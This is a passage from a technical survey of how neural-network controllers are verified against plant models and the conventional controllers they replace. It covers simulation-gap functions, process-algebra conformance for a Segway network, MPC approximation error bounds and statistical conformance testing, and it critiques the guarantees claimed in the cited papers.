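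If the simulator does something the model excludes, the proof no longer applies. The brake that accelerates is one example. Prebet and colleagues found another when they replaced the second network's action with an emergency stop in the simulated crashes. According to the proof, braking should have kept the car safe, but it still crashed in 181 cases in the default setting and 40 in the braking setting.

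The cause was highway-env's use of the Euler method, which advances time in small steps. In the method's basic form, a car moves through each step at the speed it had at the start, so a braking car travels slightly too far. With ten steps per second, the car in the example needs 91.5 metres instead of 90 to stop from 30 metres per second, and the car in front needs 41 instead of 40. If they start 55.2 metres apart, they stop with 20 centimetres to spare in the exact model but collide in the simulation. With a hundred steps per second, they no longer collide. Almost all the crashes caused by the network itself remained when Prebet and colleagues used finer steps.

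The mismatch also affected the shield, which normally checks actions only while the observed motion fits the plant model. In early experiments, the motion deviated from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the rule so that the shield checked only whether the current state was inside the invariant. They also had to widen the invariant's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The proof assumes that the plant model is right, so the absence of crashes with the shield is only a test result.

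The model and simulator also differ in sensing. Bombarda and colleagues report that the agents can observe cars only up to 200 metres away, whereas the model's controller always has the other car's position. At 40 metres per second, with guaranteed braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 267 metres to stop, so a stationary car could come into view too late for the moving car to stop before reaching it.

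Prebet and colleagues mostly treat their model as correct and the simulator as wrong. For the brake, they can justify this with the written specification. But they acknowledge that many projects have no such document, and then the model may need changing instead.

### Simulation-gap functions

Another approach is to measure the difference between model and simulator and include it in the model. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, do this with a simulation-gap function. Let f(x, u) be the state that the model predicts one time step after state x under action u, and let F(x, u) be the state that the simulator produces. The function γ bounds the difference in each state variable i:

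|Fᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u) for every state x and action u.

If this holds, every step of the simulator is also a step of an enlarged model, whose next state can be anything between f − γ and f + γ. So the simulator refines the enlarged model, and is safe if the enlarged model is safe.

The simulator's equations are unknown, so Sangeerth and colleagues run it and the model from a grid of states and compare the results. Suppose the two differ by at most 0.02 at every grid point, every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, and the difference changes by at most 3 per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant of 3). Then the difference is at most 0.02 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.05 everywhere. The actual method fits a formula in x and u to the grid points, so the bound can be smaller where the model is more accurate.

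They tried this on a pendulum, using a textbook model and the physics simulator PyBullet. Reducing the grid radius from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest bound on the angular velocity's error from 0.2028 to 0.0555. A controller designed on the plain model let the simulated pendulum leave its permitted region, while one designed on the enlarged model kept it inside but worked from a smaller set of starting states.

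A badly chosen formula for γ makes the bound too loose, so Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network to represent γ in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*. The margin between grid points must then also account for the network's Lipschitz constant. For a wheeled robot, their constants give a margin of about 0.2 metres, although the network's output is at most 0.11.

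Both methods assume that the simulator always responds the same way to the same state and action, but simulators with realistic sensors and motors are noisy. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a controller based on the 2024 method 1,000 times from the same starting point, and the simulated robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. Their new method bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the average next state. They estimate that average from 1,000 repetitions for each state and action, and use Chebyshev's inequality to limit the probability of a large error in the estimate. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The paper states that the expected path reaches the target and avoids the obstacles with a guarantee of 95.95%.

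### How strong the guarantees are

Sangeerth and colleagues claim "100% correctness guarantees" in their 2024 paper, but their bound is valid only if the Lipschitz constants are large enough, and they estimate these constants from a finite number of samples. If the simulator differs sharply from the model in a narrow region between the samples, the estimate can be too low and the bound can be false.

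The guarantee in the 2026 paper is about the average path, which can avoid an obstacle that individual runs hit. The proof of its confidence level uses Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to one state and action at a time, but treats the result as if it held for all of them at once. The variance bounds printed for the robot also give a confidence level of about 57% in the paper's own formula, not 95.95%.

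A more basic difficulty is that the error bounds are larger than the changes the controllers can make in one time step. In the 2024 pendulum example, the strongest torque changes the angular velocity by 0.018 per step, but the printed bound on the model's error is above 0.04 throughout the region where the pendulum has to stay. If the error could take any value within this bound, it would overpower the motor, and no controller could keep the pendulum in the region. In the 2026 example, the robot moves at most 0.01 metres per step, but the bound on its position error is about 0.11 metres. The controllers worked in the simulations, but a worst-case argument with these numbers can't explain why. Both papers omit the details of how the controllers were computed.

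The highway model could easily be enlarged to include a small error such as the one from the Euler method. In the example, allowing an extra half metre of distance is enough at ten steps per second. The misconfigured brake causes a larger error. A car at 10 metres per second should slow to 5 within a second, but the simulator may accelerate it towards 15. A model enlarged to allow for this would have no reliable brake, so braking could no longer serve as the fallback. This error calls for correcting the model or the configuration instead.

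All three methods compare a model with a simulator and assume that the simulator is close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues list measurements on real systems as future work. Their current procedure would be hard to run on hardware because it needs 1,000 repetitions from each of many exactly chosen states. Collecting the robot's data took 8.7 hours even in simulation.

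## Conformance within a numerical tolerance in process algebra

Prebet and colleagues compared their highway networks with an envelope that often allows several actions. When a network is meant to replace an existing controller, the obvious specification is that controller, which allows only one output for each input. A trained network will almost never reproduce those outputs exactly, so Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, relaxed refinement by a stated tolerance and called the result conformance. Attala developed the idea in later papers with Ana Cavalcanti, Jim Woodcock and others at the University of York.

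Their main example is a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep itself upright. They replace one of its controllers with a neural network and want the proofs about the rest of the software to remain useful.

### Robot software as communicating processes

RoboChart is a language for describing a robot's control software in diagrams. A model contains a robotic platform, which lists the sensor readings and motor commands available to the software, and one or more controllers, which are usually state machines. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock added controllers defined by a trained neural network to RoboChart.

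Each controller has a precise meaning as a process in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for systems whose parts exchange messages. A process takes part in events, each of which is the instantaneous communication of a value over a named channel. The process `c?x → Q` receives a value over channel c, calls it x and continues as Q. The process `c!v → Q` sends v over c and continues as Q, and `SKIP` finishes. Parallel processes perform the events on their shared channels together, so one can send only when the other is ready to receive.

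The controller that the network replaces is called AnglePID. It receives the Segway's tilt and the rate at which the tilt is changing, and calculates a contribution to the motor speed. With simplified channel names, one cycle is

`tilt?x → rate?y → out!(P·x + D·y) → SKIP`

where P and D are constants.

The method applies to controllers that receive all their inputs before sending any output and keep no memory between cycles. A full PID controller doesn't qualify because it adds up past errors. Despite its name, AnglePID doesn't do this, and it doesn't need to store the previous tilt because a gyroscope measures the rate directly. AnglePID was originally an operation inside a larger state machine. Attala moved it into its own controller and reports that the old and new models refine each other.

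### A network as parallel processes

The replacement network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. With the weights printed in the thesis, rounded to four decimals, the two neurons are the processes

- Hidden neuron: `tilt?x → rate?y → h!ReLU(1.2284x + 0.1329y + 0.1254) → SKIP`
- Output neuron: `h?z → out!ReLU(0.7446z − 0.1078) → SKIP`

The network is the parallel composition of these processes, repeated forever. Both use channel h, so the output neuron waits for the hidden neuron's result. For the inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the hidden neuron sends 0.766 and the output neuron sends 0.463. The model hides channel h from the rest of the software, which can access only the two inputs and the output. In a larger network, a neuron sends its result to every neuron in the next layer through a single shared event.

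This compact form follows an example in the slides of Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024), *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*. The full translation splits each neuron further. Each incoming connection has a process that multiplies the value by the connection's weight, and another process sums the products and the bias and applies the activation function.

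Neurons in the same layer can compute in any order. Attala used FDR, a model checker for CSP, to show for various network sizes that a version with a fixed order is equivalent. The later proofs treat the network as a single function from inputs to outputs, so the parallel structure contributes little to reasoning about a feed-forward network on its own. It is useful for connecting the network to the other controllers in the model, which run at the same time.

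In *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025) switched from CSP to Circus, which combines CSP with a language for describing data. They also added a process that scales the sensor values to the range used in training and scales the network's output back.

### Refusals and reactive contracts

A process that receives both inputs and then stops forever never sends a wrong output, so it would refine AnglePID if refinement compared only traces. The same problem arises with a program that has no runs, which refines every specification.

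CSP avoids it by also recording refusals, the events that a process will not take part in while it waits. The stopped process fails the comparison because it refuses to send a result, which AnglePID can't do once it has both inputs. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes three core models of CSP: one records traces, one adds refusals, and one also covers divergence, in which a process stays busy internally forever without communicating. The work on neural components uses the third.

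The York group writes the behaviour of a process as a reactive contract with three parts. For one cycle of AnglePID, they are:

- Precondition: true. This part says when the process is free of divergence, and AnglePID always is.
- Pericondition: a description of the process while it waits. Either nothing has happened yet and it does not refuse a tilt, or it has received a tilt x and does not refuse a rate, or it has received x and a rate y and does not refuse to send P·x + D·y.
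- Postcondition: a description of the finished cycle. The trace is x on `tilt`, y on `rate` and P·x + D·y on `out`.

One contract refines another if its precondition is the same or weaker and its other two parts are the same or stronger. A refinement of AnglePID must accept inputs whenever AnglePID does and send the same result. With the network's internal events hidden, its contract has the same form as AnglePID's, except that the network's own function replaces P·x + D·y.

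### Why exact refinement fails

For example, if P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, then for the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 AnglePID sends 0.47 and the network sends 0.463. AnglePID never sends 0.463 after those inputs, so this one mismatch is enough to make exact refinement fail.

Attala and colleagues proved exact refinement, in both directions, for a discretised network that FDR could handle. Presumably the values were too coarse to show the differences. With finer arithmetic, even copies of the same network can give different outputs. In the thesis, Attala compared Java, C++ and Python implementations on 30,000 inputs and found differences of up to 0.000001.

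### The conformance relation

Conformance widens the specification and then uses ordinary refinement. Let S be the specification, N the network, ε the tolerance and tc a set of channels. In the 2025 definition of Attala and colleagues,

N conf(ε, tc) S if and only if N refines Approx(ε, tc, S).

Approx(ε, tc, S) behaves like S, except that it can communicate any value from v − ε to v + ε wherever S can communicate v over a channel in tc. Communication on all other channels has to match S exactly. For ε = 0.085 and tc containing only `out`, Approx(ε, tc, AnglePID) can respond to the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 with any value from 0.385 to 0.555. The network's output of 0.463 is in this range.

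The earlier definition in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* approximated all outputs. Choosing which channels to approximate lets an engineer, for example, allow a tolerance on a network's numerical output while requiring a shutdown signal to be exact.

If Q exactly refines the specification P, and N conforms to Q within ε, then N also conforms to P within ε. An engineer can therefore refine an abstract model in several exact steps until it contains a controller of the required kind, and introduce the tolerance only when the network replaces that controller.

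Like approximate simulation, conformance is not transitive for a fixed tolerance. Attala concludes from this that it can't be used to compare networks with each other. That seems too pessimistic, because the tolerances add up here too.

Attala also points out that conformance is not compositional in general, so replacing one component with an approximate version may change the whole system by more than ε. Suppose another controller triggered an emergency stop whenever it received a value above 0.5 on `out`. For the inputs above, AnglePID would send 0.47 and cause no stop, but a conforming network could send 0.52 and cause one, a difference that can't be expressed as a numerical tolerance.

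Repeating the network's own cycle is safe, though. The network has no memory, so an error in one cycle doesn't enter the next calculation inside the software.

### Reducing conformance to an error bound

Proving conformance directly would mean comparing contracts full of traces and refusals. Attala and colleagues prove a theorem that removes them. It applies when the specification has the cyclic, memoryless form described above. Let p(x, y) be true when the specification allows the outputs y for the inputs x. The theorem states that the network conforms to the specification within ε if

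for all x and y with p(x, y), every output of the network on x is within ε of the corresponding component of y.

The proof can leave out most of the two contracts because their forms match. Both processes wait for the same inputs and then send the same number of outputs, so only the output values can differ.

For AnglePID, p(x, y) means that y = P·x₁ + D·x₂, and the condition is a bound on the network's error. The query is open-loop, as in the work on control envelopes, but it checks whether the network matches a function rather than whether its action is safe.

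The condition is much too strict for specifications that leave a real choice, because the network has to be close to *every* output that the specification allows. At p = 1 and T = 0.5, the envelope for the car on a line allows any velocity above −2, and no number is within 0.085 of all of those. A network that always outputs one of them would meet the definition of conformance, but this theorem can't prove it. The method is therefore suited to replacing a conventional controller, while an envelope needs the kind of monitor that Teuber and colleagues use.

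The theorem also requires the specification to allow at least one output for every input. If the specification allowed none for some input x, the condition would be trivially true for x, even though the network still produces an output.

### Interval queries for Marabou

Marabou is a network verifier that combines logic with arithmetic, like the SMT solvers described earlier. In a comparison that Attala and colleagues cite, it proved the chosen properties twice as fast as 13 other tools. To use Marabou, Attala and colleagues replace the reference function F with a constant on each small piece of the input space.

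This works when every input has a bounded range and F is monotone. Suppose F increases with every input, and consider a box of inputs with lowest corner l and highest corner u. For every x in the box, F(l) ≤ F(x) ≤ F(u). The 2025 theorem asks Marabou to find an x in the box for which

N(x) ≥ F(l) + ε + δ or N(x) ≤ F(u) − ε − δ.

F(l) and F(u) are constants, so the query is linear even if F is not. If no such x exists, the network's output is less than F(l) + ε + δ, and therefore less than F(x) + ε + δ. The lower side works the same way. If F decreases with an input, that input's endpoints have to be swapped.

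The query includes the small number δ because Marabou doesn't support strict inequalities, and an error violates the bound only if it is strictly greater than ε. As printed, the query proves only that the error is less than ε + δ. Without δ, it would prove the bound for ε itself, but it would also reject a network whose error is exactly ε. With δ = 0.000001, the difference hardly matters in practice.

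*Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* uses an older version of the query with a larger gap. Its two bounds are F(l) − ε and F(u) + ε, so even if Marabou finds no violation, the error can exceed ε by as much as F varies across the box. The 2025 version swaps l and u in these bounds, which makes the test strict enough.

A box can fail the check even when the network's error is below ε, because the query compares every output in the box with both corners. Smaller boxes reduce this problem. For example, suppose F is P·x₁ + D·x₂ with P + D = 1, and each input range from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 intervals. F then varies by 0.01 within a box, so the smallest tolerance that Marabou can confirm may be about 0.01 larger than the true error.

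The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 intervals per input, two inputs need 10,000 boxes, and the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network would need ten billion. If F is linear, the boxes are unnecessary. Copying the inputs to the output layer lets a verifier work with N(x) − F(x) directly, and one query for each side of the bound covers the whole range.

### The Segway network

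Attala and colleagues report verifying the Segway network with ε = 0.085, inputs between 0 and 1, 100 intervals and δ = 0.000001. However, the paper contradicts itself about the reference function and is unclear about which inputs the queries cover.

It first describes AnglePID's output as the product of a term for the tilt and a term for the rate, but the Marabou query contains their sum. The sum is correct, since the state machine in Attala's thesis and the contract derived from it both add the two terms. The trained network's behavior also supports the sum. For the inputs 1 and 0, the product is zero, but the network with the printed weights outputs 0.90. A specification with a product would therefore need a tolerance more than ten times as large as the one reported.

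The doubt about coverage is more serious. A complete check has to combine every tilt interval with every rate interval, which makes 10,000 queries. The thesis accordingly has one condition for each pair of intervals. The 2025 paper, however, describes one query for each interval, and its printed query uses the endpoints of the same interval for both inputs. Read literally, this gives 100 queries, which cover only the boxes along the diagonal, where the tilt and the rate are about equal, and these make up 1% of the input square.

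It is easy to see how much such a check could miss. For inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden neuron is always on, so with the printed weights the network computes

N(x, y) = max(0, 0.915x + 0.099y − 0.014).

If the network were compared with a controller that has P = D = 0.5, all 100 diagonal queries would pass by a wide margin. Along the diagonal, where x = y, that controller outputs x, and the network's output differs from x by less than 0.015. But for the inputs 1 and 0, the controller outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 0.90. Queries on the diagonal can't detect that the network gives far more weight to the tilt than this controller does.

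The published description therefore doesn't make clear whether the tolerance of 0.085 was proved for all inputs or only for some. The missing queries would take little compute on a network this small. The exact error can also be found by hand if P and D are known. Both functions are piecewise linear, so the largest difference occurs at a corner of the input square or at one of the two points on its edges where the network's output becomes nonzero. With P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, the largest error is about 0.015, at a tilt of 0 and a rate of 1.

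The example is also too simple to show much about networks in general. AnglePID is linear, and for nonnegative inputs and constants, a hidden neuron with weights P and D and no bias would reproduce it exactly in real arithmetic. The tolerance here comes entirely from training and from the way the check is done. That tolerance, 0.085, is 8.5% of the output range, which is not small. If the range is symmetric about zero, the error can reach 17% of the strongest command in either direction.

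### From the network to the motor commands

The RoboChart model makes it possible to extend the result about the network to the whole control program. To compute each motor command, the software adds the outputs of AnglePID and the speed controller, then adds the rotation controller's output for the right motor or subtracts it for the left. For equal inputs, an error in AnglePID's output therefore reaches each motor command without growing.

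Attala and colleagues proved in Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant, that both motor speeds in the original program equal the tilt multiplied by P if the tilt is between −maxAngle and maxAngle, P is not zero and all the other controller constants are zero. They state that the program with the network has the same property, up to a tolerance. This requires a conformance proof for the same constants, including a D of zero, so a result for AnglePID with a nonzero D can't simply be reused.

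The bounded input range also needs justification. The program stops the motors when the tilt is outside the range from −maxAngle to maxAngle, so the network's output doesn't matter there. The program has no such rule for the rate, so something else, such as the measuring limits of the gyroscope, has to guarantee that the rate stays within the checked range.

### What lies outside the software

None of this shows that the Segway stays upright, because the model represents the robotic platform as a list of sensor events and motor operations, with no equation connecting them. After a command to drive forwards at full speed, the next tilt reading can be anything. The range from −maxAngle to maxAngle is meant to contain the tilts from which the Segway can recover, but in the model maxAngle is just a constant. Attala and colleagues contrast their approach with hybrid automata, which include the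 physical process, and mention a related notation that could describe physical behaviour alongside a RoboChart model.

Conformance compares the two controllers on equal inputs. On a real Segway, the first slightly different motor command changes the next tilt, so the network and AnglePID, each running on its own vehicle, soon receive different inputs. In every cycle, the network's output is still within ε of what AnglePID would have sent for the current readings. How far the two vehicles drift apart depends on the plant.

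The contracts also record the order of events but not their times, so a network that sent a perfect answer a second too late would conform, although a Segway could fall over in that second. RoboChart has a timed semantics, and the 2024 slides by Attala and colleagues list timed models of neural components as future work.

Part of the proof process was still manual in 2025. Attala and colleagues had automated the steps from the diagram to a description in Circus that Isabelle accepts, but were still working on the translation from there to the contracts used in proofs. They also describe how Isabelle could check certificates produced by Marabou, but present this as a step towards fully integrating the two tools. Until then, the result depends on Marabou being correct, much as the cruise control result depends on N³V.

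More recent work from York deals with other parts of verification. Yan and colleagues turn written requirements into formal properties, check them with several tools and insert the results into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Their examples include an unscrewing robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. In July 2026, RoboStar (2026), the York group behind RoboChart, announced a paper on automated assume-guarantee reasoning about robot software in Isabelle. In this kind of reasoning, each component's guarantee can depend on assumptions about the others.

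## Error bounds between a network and the controller it replaces

Control engineers have studied how output errors like the Segway network's affect the plant. Most of this work is on model predictive control (MPC), which comes with stability proofs but is slow.

At every time step, an MPC controller computes the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective over a fixed number of future steps, subject to limits on states and actions. It applies only the first action, then measures the new state and repeats the computation. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, consider a power converter whose controller has to run 10,000 times per second on a cheap microcontroller. For a linear plant with a quadratic objective, an engineer can compute the control law in advance as a piecewise affine function, but the number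 of pieces can grow exponentially. They cite an earlier example in which the exact law took 518 kB of memory and 12.9 milliseconds per evaluation, while a neural network needed 17 kB and 1.5 milliseconds. However, the network only approximates the MPC controller, so the controller's stability proof doesn't apply to it.

### How errors grow in the loop

Suppose two copies of a plant start in the same state, one controlled by the MPC and the other by the network. Let d be the distance between their states. Assume that the MPC's loop multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a in each step, and that the network's error shifts the next state by at most ε. Then the next distance is at most a·d + ε, and after n steps

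d ≤ ε(1 + a + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = ε(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a) if a ≠ 1.

If a is below 1, the distance stays below ε/(1 − a) forever. For a = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1. For a = 1, the bound grows by 0.01 per step and reaches 0.2 after 20 steps. For a = 1.2, the bound reaches 1.87 after 20 steps and 73 after 40.

A small output error is enough to guarantee safety if the MPC's loop pulls nearby trajectories together and the safety margin is larger than ε/(1 − a). If the loop pushes them apart, a small error is enough only for a short manoeuvre. With a = 1.2, the bound is still only 0.07 after five steps. The value of a depends on how distance is measured. In a stable linear loop, deviations may grow briefly before they shrink, but there is a measure of distance that gives an a below 1.

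The bound ε has to hold at every state the plant reaches under the network, and a small error on the training data doesn't ensure this. Suppose a plant updates y to 0.5y + u at each step, and the reference controller always outputs u = 0. If every training run starts at y = 0, then y = 0 throughout the data. A network that computes u = 0.7y + 0.01 has an error of 0.01 on these data, and using that error in the formula with a = 0.5 gives a drift below 0.02. But when the network controls the plant, y becomes 1.2y + 0.01 at each step and reaches 1.87 after 20 steps. A worst-case check over y between −R and R would catch this, because the largest error there is 0.7R + 0.01 and the formula then allows a drift of 1.4R + 0.02. This is more than R, so the bound can't guarantee, for any R, that the plant stays in the region checked.

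*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, even if the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, on some tasks every smooth, deterministic imitator does exponentially worse in operation than on the expert's data. The proof uses two plants that the learner can't distinguish using the data, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who knows the plant. The paper also shows that ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies exploratory data as a remedy, along with executing several predicted actions before observing the state again.

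### Computing the worst-case error

Schwan and colleagues compute the largest difference γ between the MPC's action and the network's over a bounded region of states. They encode both controllers in a single mixed-integer program, with linear constraints and some variables restricted to 0 or 1.

For a ReLU neuron with an input z between −2 and 3, the output u and a binary variable b satisfy

u ≥ 0, u ≥ z, u ≤ 3b, u ≤ z + 2(1 − b).

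If b = 1, the second and fourth constraints force u = z. If b = 0, the first and third force u = 0. The constraints therefore describe the neuron exactly.

The MPC needs a different encoding because its action is the solution of an optimisation problem. With a linear plant and a quadratic cost, standard optimality conditions identify the problem's only solution. Each limit has a multiplier, which measures how much the limit raises the cost. At the optimum, either the plan is at the limit or the multiplier is zero, and a binary variable records which. The solver can then search over states, neurons and limits together. It returns the exact value of γ and a state where the difference is that large.

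In the experiments, solving times grew exponentially with the number of neurons, since each neuron adds a binary variable. A longer planning horizon also slowed the solver because it adds constraints. But the number of binary variables doesn't depend on the number of inputs, unlike the number of boxes in the Segway check.

### A robust controller that absorbs the error

Tube MPC is a variant of model predictive control that tolerates disturbances up to a designer-chosen size γ̂. It plans for an undisturbed plant and uses linear feedback to keep the real state in a narrow tube around the plan. It tightens the limits on the plan so that the whole tube stays within the original limits.

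A network whose error is at most γ̂ behaves like the tube MPC under a disturbance that the MPC was designed to tolerate. So if γ ≤ γ̂, the network respects all the limits and brings the plant into a small set around the target. In one dimension, if the feedback multiplies deviations by a and the disturbance shifts the next state by at most ε, this set is the interval from −ε/(1 − a) to ε/(1 − a). Schwan and colleagues switch from the network to the linear feedback once the plant is inside the set, so that it reaches the target itself.

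They tested this on a model of the power converter. The controller sets the duty cycle, the fraction of time for which a switch is on, and the tube MPC tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1. A network with two layers of 50 neurons had a worst-case error of 0.073, which is small enough to prove it stable from every state in which the tube MPC can find a plan. In practice, the tolerance also has to cover distortion from the converter's switching and any other disturbance, and the network's error leaves only 0.027 for these.

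### Bounding the extra cost

The second condition of Schwan and colleagues applies to an ordinary MPC. Let J*(x) be the cost of the best plan from state x. After the MPC takes one step, it can still follow the rest of its plan, so J* falls by at least the cost of that step. A function that keeps falling until the system reaches its target is called a Lyapunov function, and finding one proves that the system is stable.

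The network's action may not be optimal. Let J(x) be the cost of the best plan that begins with this action, and ℓ(x) the cost of its first step. The condition is

J(x) − J*(x) ≤ ℓ(x) − δ|x|² for some δ > 0,

where |x| is the distance from the target. For example, suppose J* is 10, J is 12 and the first step costs 3. After that step, the remaining plan costs 9, so J* has fallen from 10 to at most 9. If J were 14, the remaining plan would cost 11 and the proof would fail.

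This condition is less conservative because it tolerates large errors where they do little harm. One approximate controller for the converter differed from the ordinary MPC by up to 0.24, almost a quarter of the duty cycle's range, but still met the condition and was therefore proved stable. The encoding also supports this controller's middle layer, which solves a small optimisation problem. On a prototype converter, the controller took at most 27.5 microseconds per action.

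Schwan and colleagues also describe a more direct check, where the solver tests whether J* itself falls after every action of the network. They compared it with a method by Fabiani and Goulart that uses the worst-case error and how steeply the error changes. On a model of a mass pushed by a force, that method could prove convergence to the target only if the error was below 0.001, which none of the trained networks achieved. The direct check proved convergence for most of the networks.

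However, both the cost condition and the direct check require the solver to handle the difference of two quadratic costs. This is a harder type of problem than computing γ, although both were faster than computing γ for the larger networks tested. The proof also covers only some region around the target, and the region that could be guaranteed for the converter was very small. At the target, the cost condition allows no error if the action affects the plant, because the best cost there is zero and any action that moves the plant away increases it.

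### Nonlinear plants

The exact encoding of the MPC relies on a linear plant. For nonlinear plants, *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) proposes choosing the error bound first and designing the training to meet it. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, develop this approach for a chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. Their robust MPC tolerates an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range. They allow an error of 0.01 at the training points and bound the slopes of the MPC and the network by 3.15 and 3.5. The error at a distance r from a training point is then at most 0.01 + 6.65r, so guaranteeing the 0.05 tolerance with this bound requires a training point within 0.006 of every state.

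This took 6.4 million training points, and halving the distance would take about 16 times as many. The trained network was about 35 times faster than the MPC, and its largest error over 16,000 test states was 0.00086, far below the bound. But the bound isn't fully proved, because Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the MPC's slope from 10,000 points, and this estimate has the same weakness as the sampled constants in simulation-gap functions. An MPC law for a nonlinear plant can also jump, so the nearest training point has to be on the same side of any jump, and dense data alone can't ensure that.

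Tolerating the error can also rule out many otherwise usable states. In a drone example from the same paper, deviations can grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, and the MPC plans 30 steps ahead without accounting for later corrections. By step 29, the growth formula gives a possible deviation of 9.4. Allowing for it reduces the usable range of heights by 31% and of speeds by 37%. The feedback in a tube MPC could keep this allowance much smaller.

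*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the tolerated error in advance, but alternates between training and statistical checks until the network stays within that error with high probability. Such checks can be slow. Schwan and colleagues cite an earlier one that took about 500 hours to reach 99% on a small problem.

Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, instead bound the extra cost and allow a constant β on top of the part that shrinks near the target. The best cost V then changes from one step to the next according to

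V(next) ≤ ρV + β, with ρ < 1,

and settles at or below β/(1 − ρ), by the same arithmetic as before. This allows some error at the target, but the plant may only come close to it.

Wang, Margellos and Cannon's argument requires a plan that respects every limit. Only 39% of the network's plans did so for a system of two water tanks. A correction procedure with at most ten small optimisation steps raised this to 99.9% and was still about 105 times faster than the full MPC. To estimate β, they divide the states into regions and sample each one. With 99% confidence, the result holds for at least 95% of the states in each region. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish stability, which requires a bound for all states.

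### Comparing outcomes statistically

A copy can also be judged by its results. Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared neural lane-keeping controllers with the MPC they imitate. They started simulated cars in random states and measured the settling time, which they defined as the time until the car's distance from the lane centre falls below a threshold. Two controllers conform within c if, for every time t, the probabilities of having settled by t differ by less than c. The test statistic is the largest such difference in the samples:

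| Neurons per layer | Largest difference from the MPC |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.98 |
| 45 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.35 |

The smallest network clearly fails, since at some moment nearly all of one controller's runs had settled and almost none of the other's had. Wang, Zarei and colleagues attribute the slightly worse result for 300 neurons to overfitting, but the data hardly support this. They plotted 200 runs per controller, and even two batches of that size from the same controller would differ by more than 0.1 about a quarter of the time.

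For n runs of each controller and a measured difference λ, the confidence in the verdict is approximately

1 − 2·exp(−n(λ − c)²).

With n = 200, λ = 0.31 and c = 0.40, this is only about 60%. To reach 99%, the test for the 45-neuron network used about 10,000 samples and found that the network conforms within 0.40. With c = 0.25, the test found that the network does not conform after about 950 samples.

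The 99% is the confidence that the test's verdict is right, not the proportion of successful runs. It may also be overstated, because the formula assumes the number of samples is fixed in advance, while the algorithm draws samples until the formula gives the desired confidence. Checking repeatedly makes a wrong verdict more likely.

Even a correct verdict gives little information about individual runs. Suppose the MPC settles in one second from half of the starting states and in three seconds from the others, and the network does the reverse. The two distributions of settling times are identical, yet every run differs by two seconds. If the network left the road once in a thousand runs, the difference between the distributions would change by at most 0.001. The test also counts a car as settled if it swings across the lane centre and out the other side. It is still useful for checking whether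 a replacement usually performs like the original, because it needs no equations for the plant and works for networks of any size.

*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) compares the output signals of two systems under the same random input. It estimates the risk that they don't conform and examines when a guarantee for one system also holds for the other.

### Linear models that contain the network

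An engineer can also build a simple controller that approximates the network, instead of comparing the network with an existing controller. For inputs p between 0 and 1, the network ReLU(p − 0.5) stays within 0.125 of the linear function 0.5p − 0.125. This linear controller with an uncertainty of ±0.125 therefore permits every output the network produces on this range, so the network refines it. Tools for analysing differential equations can handle such a controller directly.

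In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) apply this idea to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's position and heading, so the combined network's only inputs are these two and two more for variations in the scene. They divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and fit a linear model with an uncertainty range for each cell. The range must also cover any states outside the cell that the aircraft can reach during the next time step.

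The goal was to analyse a controller that acts continuously. With a fixed control rate, the analysis has to overestimate the possible states at every step, and these errors accumulate. The analysis could show that the aircraft stays on the runway from 90% of the cells at 1 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz, although a faster controller normally steers better. With the linear models, the figure for continuous control was 84%.

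This result holds only if the linear models contain the network's output, which is an open-loop query. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to check this with alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum, but for about 80% of the cells neither tool could prove or refute containment, even with 12 hours for alpha-beta-CROWN. Most of the other cells passed, but in a few the network's output went about 5% beyond the uncertainty range. They then widened all the ranges by 10%, which lowered the figure for continuous control to 83%. The paper reports no proof that the wider ranges contain the network's output in every cell, so the 83% still depends on that assumption.

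## Finite abstractions of the plant and the controllers built on them

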